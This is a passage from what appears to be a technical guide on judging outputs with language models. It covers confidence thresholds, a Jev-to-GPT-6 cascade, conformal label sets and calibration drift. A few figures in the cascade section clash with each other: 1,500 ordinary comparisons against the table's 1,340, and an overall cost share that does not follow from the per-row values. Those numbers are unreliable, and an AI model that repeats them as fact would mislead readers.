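| Accept when Jev's confidence is | Share accepted | Errors among those accepted |
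|---|---|---|
| anything | 100% | 11.5% |
| 0.9 or more | 77% | 5.3% |
| 1.0 | 48% | 2.2% |

The error rate among accepted items is an average, so items near the threshold are riskier than it suggests. Moving from the second row to the third sends 1,412 more items to review and catches about 147 errors, so 10.4 percent of those items were wrong. With a cost of 10 per error and 1 per review, reviewing them saves about 1,470 and costs 1,412, which is close to break-even. The acceptable error rate of one in ten applies to the last items accepted. A user who lowers the threshold until 10 percent of all accepted items are wrong will accept many items that should have been reviewed.

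With a target of 95 percent accuracy, about 58 to 60 percent of Islam's banking messages could skip human review. The threshold came from labelled items, as in the test by Plaut and colleagues, and didn't need calibrated scores. Calibration is useful when costs change or differ between customers, because the user can calculate a new threshold without new labels.

### Tuning the threshold on 100 conversations

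The services behind decision models turn a score into a yes or no at a threshold of 0.50 unless the user sets a different one. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed people keeping this default without checking it. They point out that a model could score every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would then separate the two groups, but the default would miss every failure.

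Husain and Saha tested six decision models on 100 logged conversations of an AI agent that handles apartment leasing. People had marked which conversations contained an error, such as a failed booking. For an automatic alert, Husain and Saha wanted at least 80 percent precision (the share of flagged conversations that contain an error) and at least 80 percent recall (the share of conversations with an error that the model flags). Only Perplexity's model, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's model could reach both targets at any single threshold. Tuning helped those three less than it helped Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash, which both still fell short.

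Husain and Saha recommend keeping the test separate from the tuning by dividing the items into five parts, choosing the threshold on four, measuring on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test. They also recommend reporting when no threshold meets the minimum, instead of lowering the minimum without saying so. Estimates from 100 conversations are still rough. If half of the conversations contained an error, a measured recall of 80 percent would have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so a model that measured just above the minimum could easily have a true recall below it.

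### Accepting Jev's verdict or asking GPT-6

The reviewer can also be a stronger model, as in the cascades that Liu and colleagues built for hallucinations. Li and colleagues tested a cascade on choosing the better reply in each of 1,610 pairs. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the program averaged the probabilities. If the average was at least 0.9, the program accepted Jev's choice. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair without being given Jev's choice. Li and colleagues set the threshold beforehand, using 96 other pairs.

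| Pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,340 ordinary comparisons | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| 270 that need reasoning | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All 1,610 | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |

The cascade could beat GPT-6 because the two models got different pairs wrong. On the full set of 1,500 ordinary comparisons, Jev was right on 60 that GPT-6 got wrong, and GPT-6 was right on 54 that Jev got wrong. Most of the saving also came from these easier comparisons, because the program had to call GPT-6 on most pairs where Jev was weak.

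About 15 percent of Jev's errors passed the threshold, leaving roughly 22 wrong verdicts among 1,100 accepted ones. A second opinion would also have missed many confident errors. In the wider set, Jev's confidence was 1 on 2,332 judgments, and Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of them.

Jev made more high-confidence errors when the worse reply was the more elaborate one. On such pairs, it was wrong on 26 of the 151 verdicts it scored between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 7 of 136 when the replies had the same style. On long answers with nothing to check them against, Jev agreed with human labels 53.5 percent of the time at an average confidence of 0.91. Its error AUROC there was 0.498, about the same as chance, so no confidence threshold would have helped filter out the errors.

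The right threshold varied widely by task. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, the cascade needed second opinions on none of the ordinary comparisons, 11 percent of the items that involved checking answers against evidence, and 90 percent of the comparisons that need reasoning.

Li and colleagues also found that a threshold chosen from few labels often makes the cascade lose more points than intended. They took the lowest threshold at which the cascade lost at most 2 percentage points to the stronger model on a random sample of labeled pairs. Over many such samples, the cascade lost more than 2 points on the remaining pairs in 40 to 50 percent of cases. In one test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second model, this method gave a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on the pairs that need reasoning.

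A more cautious rule allows for the luck of the sample. For each labelled item, let $d$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger model is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule then requires

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \;\ge\; -0.02$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of $d$, $s_d$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of labels. With about 100 labels, this reduced the risk of losing more than 2 points to about 5 percent. Choosing a separate threshold for each kind of task reduced it to below 1 percent.

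They then tried the cautious rule live on 570 pairs from two new and difficult collections, with 100 labels for each. It chose thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The cascade was 90.2 percent accurate, the same as GPT-6, while Jev alone reached 76.1 percent. But the cascade sent 74 percent of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost and almost no time. A threshold should send many pairs to the second model when the first is weak, so a cheap first model saves little money on tasks it does badly.

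### A set of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. For a guarantee of 90 percent, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take a labelled sample, for example 99 items, and for each one subtract the probability of its correct label from 1. The result is large when the model was badly wrong.
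2. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the 90th. For $n$ items and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
3. If that number is 0.85, give each new item every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

A support ticket with probabilities of 0.60 for "refund", 0.30 for "cancellation" and little for anything else gets a set containing both labels, while one with 0.97 for "refund" gets a set with only that label. The system can accept the label automatically when the set has only one, and a person can choose from a longer set. In a true-or-false task, a set with both labels amounts to deferral.

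The guarantee holds because the new item's number, when ranked with those of the 99 old items, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It falls in the first 90 places at least 90 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct label. This is true even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor, although a bad model produces large sets.

The argument does require exchangeability, meaning that the new item might just as well have been one of the sample. A sample from last year's tickets doesn't guarantee anything about tickets for a new product. The guarantee is also an average over all items. If 80 percent of the items are easy and their sets contain the correct label 97 percent of the time, the overall rate is still 90 percent even if the sets for the hard items contain the correct label only 62 percent of the time.

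In Islam's results, Jev gave the correct label a probability of exactly zero for 6.2 percent of the banking messages. A guarantee that 95 percent of sets contain the correct label would have to cover some of those messages, so the cut-off would fall to zero and every set would contain all 77 labels. Falling back to Jev's second choice would not find the correct label for those messages either.

Related guarantees exist for single verdicts. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jung, Brahman and Choi, *Trust or Escalate*, which arranges language models in a cascade and guarantees a level of agreement with human judges.

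### What makes a correction expire

A new version of a model can shift the scores even if it performs better. ZeroEntropy (2026), a company that sells search models, describes an upgrade that ranks documents better but gives relevant ones lower scores. A cut-off of 0.50 that worked before the upgrade then removes good documents, and about a quarter of the traffic falls on the wrong side of it. Where a service allows it, users should specify a fixed model version by name, as *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* did, and refit the correction before switching to another version.

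New wording can have the same effect. In tests by Li and colleagues, Jev changed none of its verdicts when they repeated a request, but changed 4 of 48 when they paraphrased the instructions. Asking a yes-or-no question instead of offering two labels moved its probabilities by 0.055 on average. A threshold of 0.90 fitted for one format may therefore be wrong for the other.

A changed mix of items is harder to notice, because nobody has to touch the program for it to happen. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, illustrates it with a rain forecast that loses its calibration when the weather becomes drier. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the reason in one formula, here written for the event that a label is right:

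$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score}) = \sum_{g} P(\text{right} \mid g, \text{score})\,P(g \mid \text{score})$$

The sum runs over the groups $g$ that share a score. Suppose 80 percent of the messages with a score of 0.90 are in English, and the model labels them correctly 95 percent of the time. The rest are in other languages, and it labels them correctly 70 percent of the time. The average accuracy is 0.90, so the score is calibrated. If the company expands abroad and the two shares become equal, the accuracy at that score falls to 0.825, although the model handles each message as before. A change in how common each label is also shifts the scores. The base-rate calculation for hallucinations can correct for that change without new labels, but not for a change in the kinds of item.

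The easiest warning sign to monitor is the share of items that score above the threshold, because it requires no hand labeling. If the share has been 60 percent for months and jumps to 75, something has changed. But the model can make more errors without its scores changing, so some accepted items still need to be checked by hand. If 200 are checked, a drop in accuracy from 95 to 90 percent is about three standard errors, which is enough to notice.
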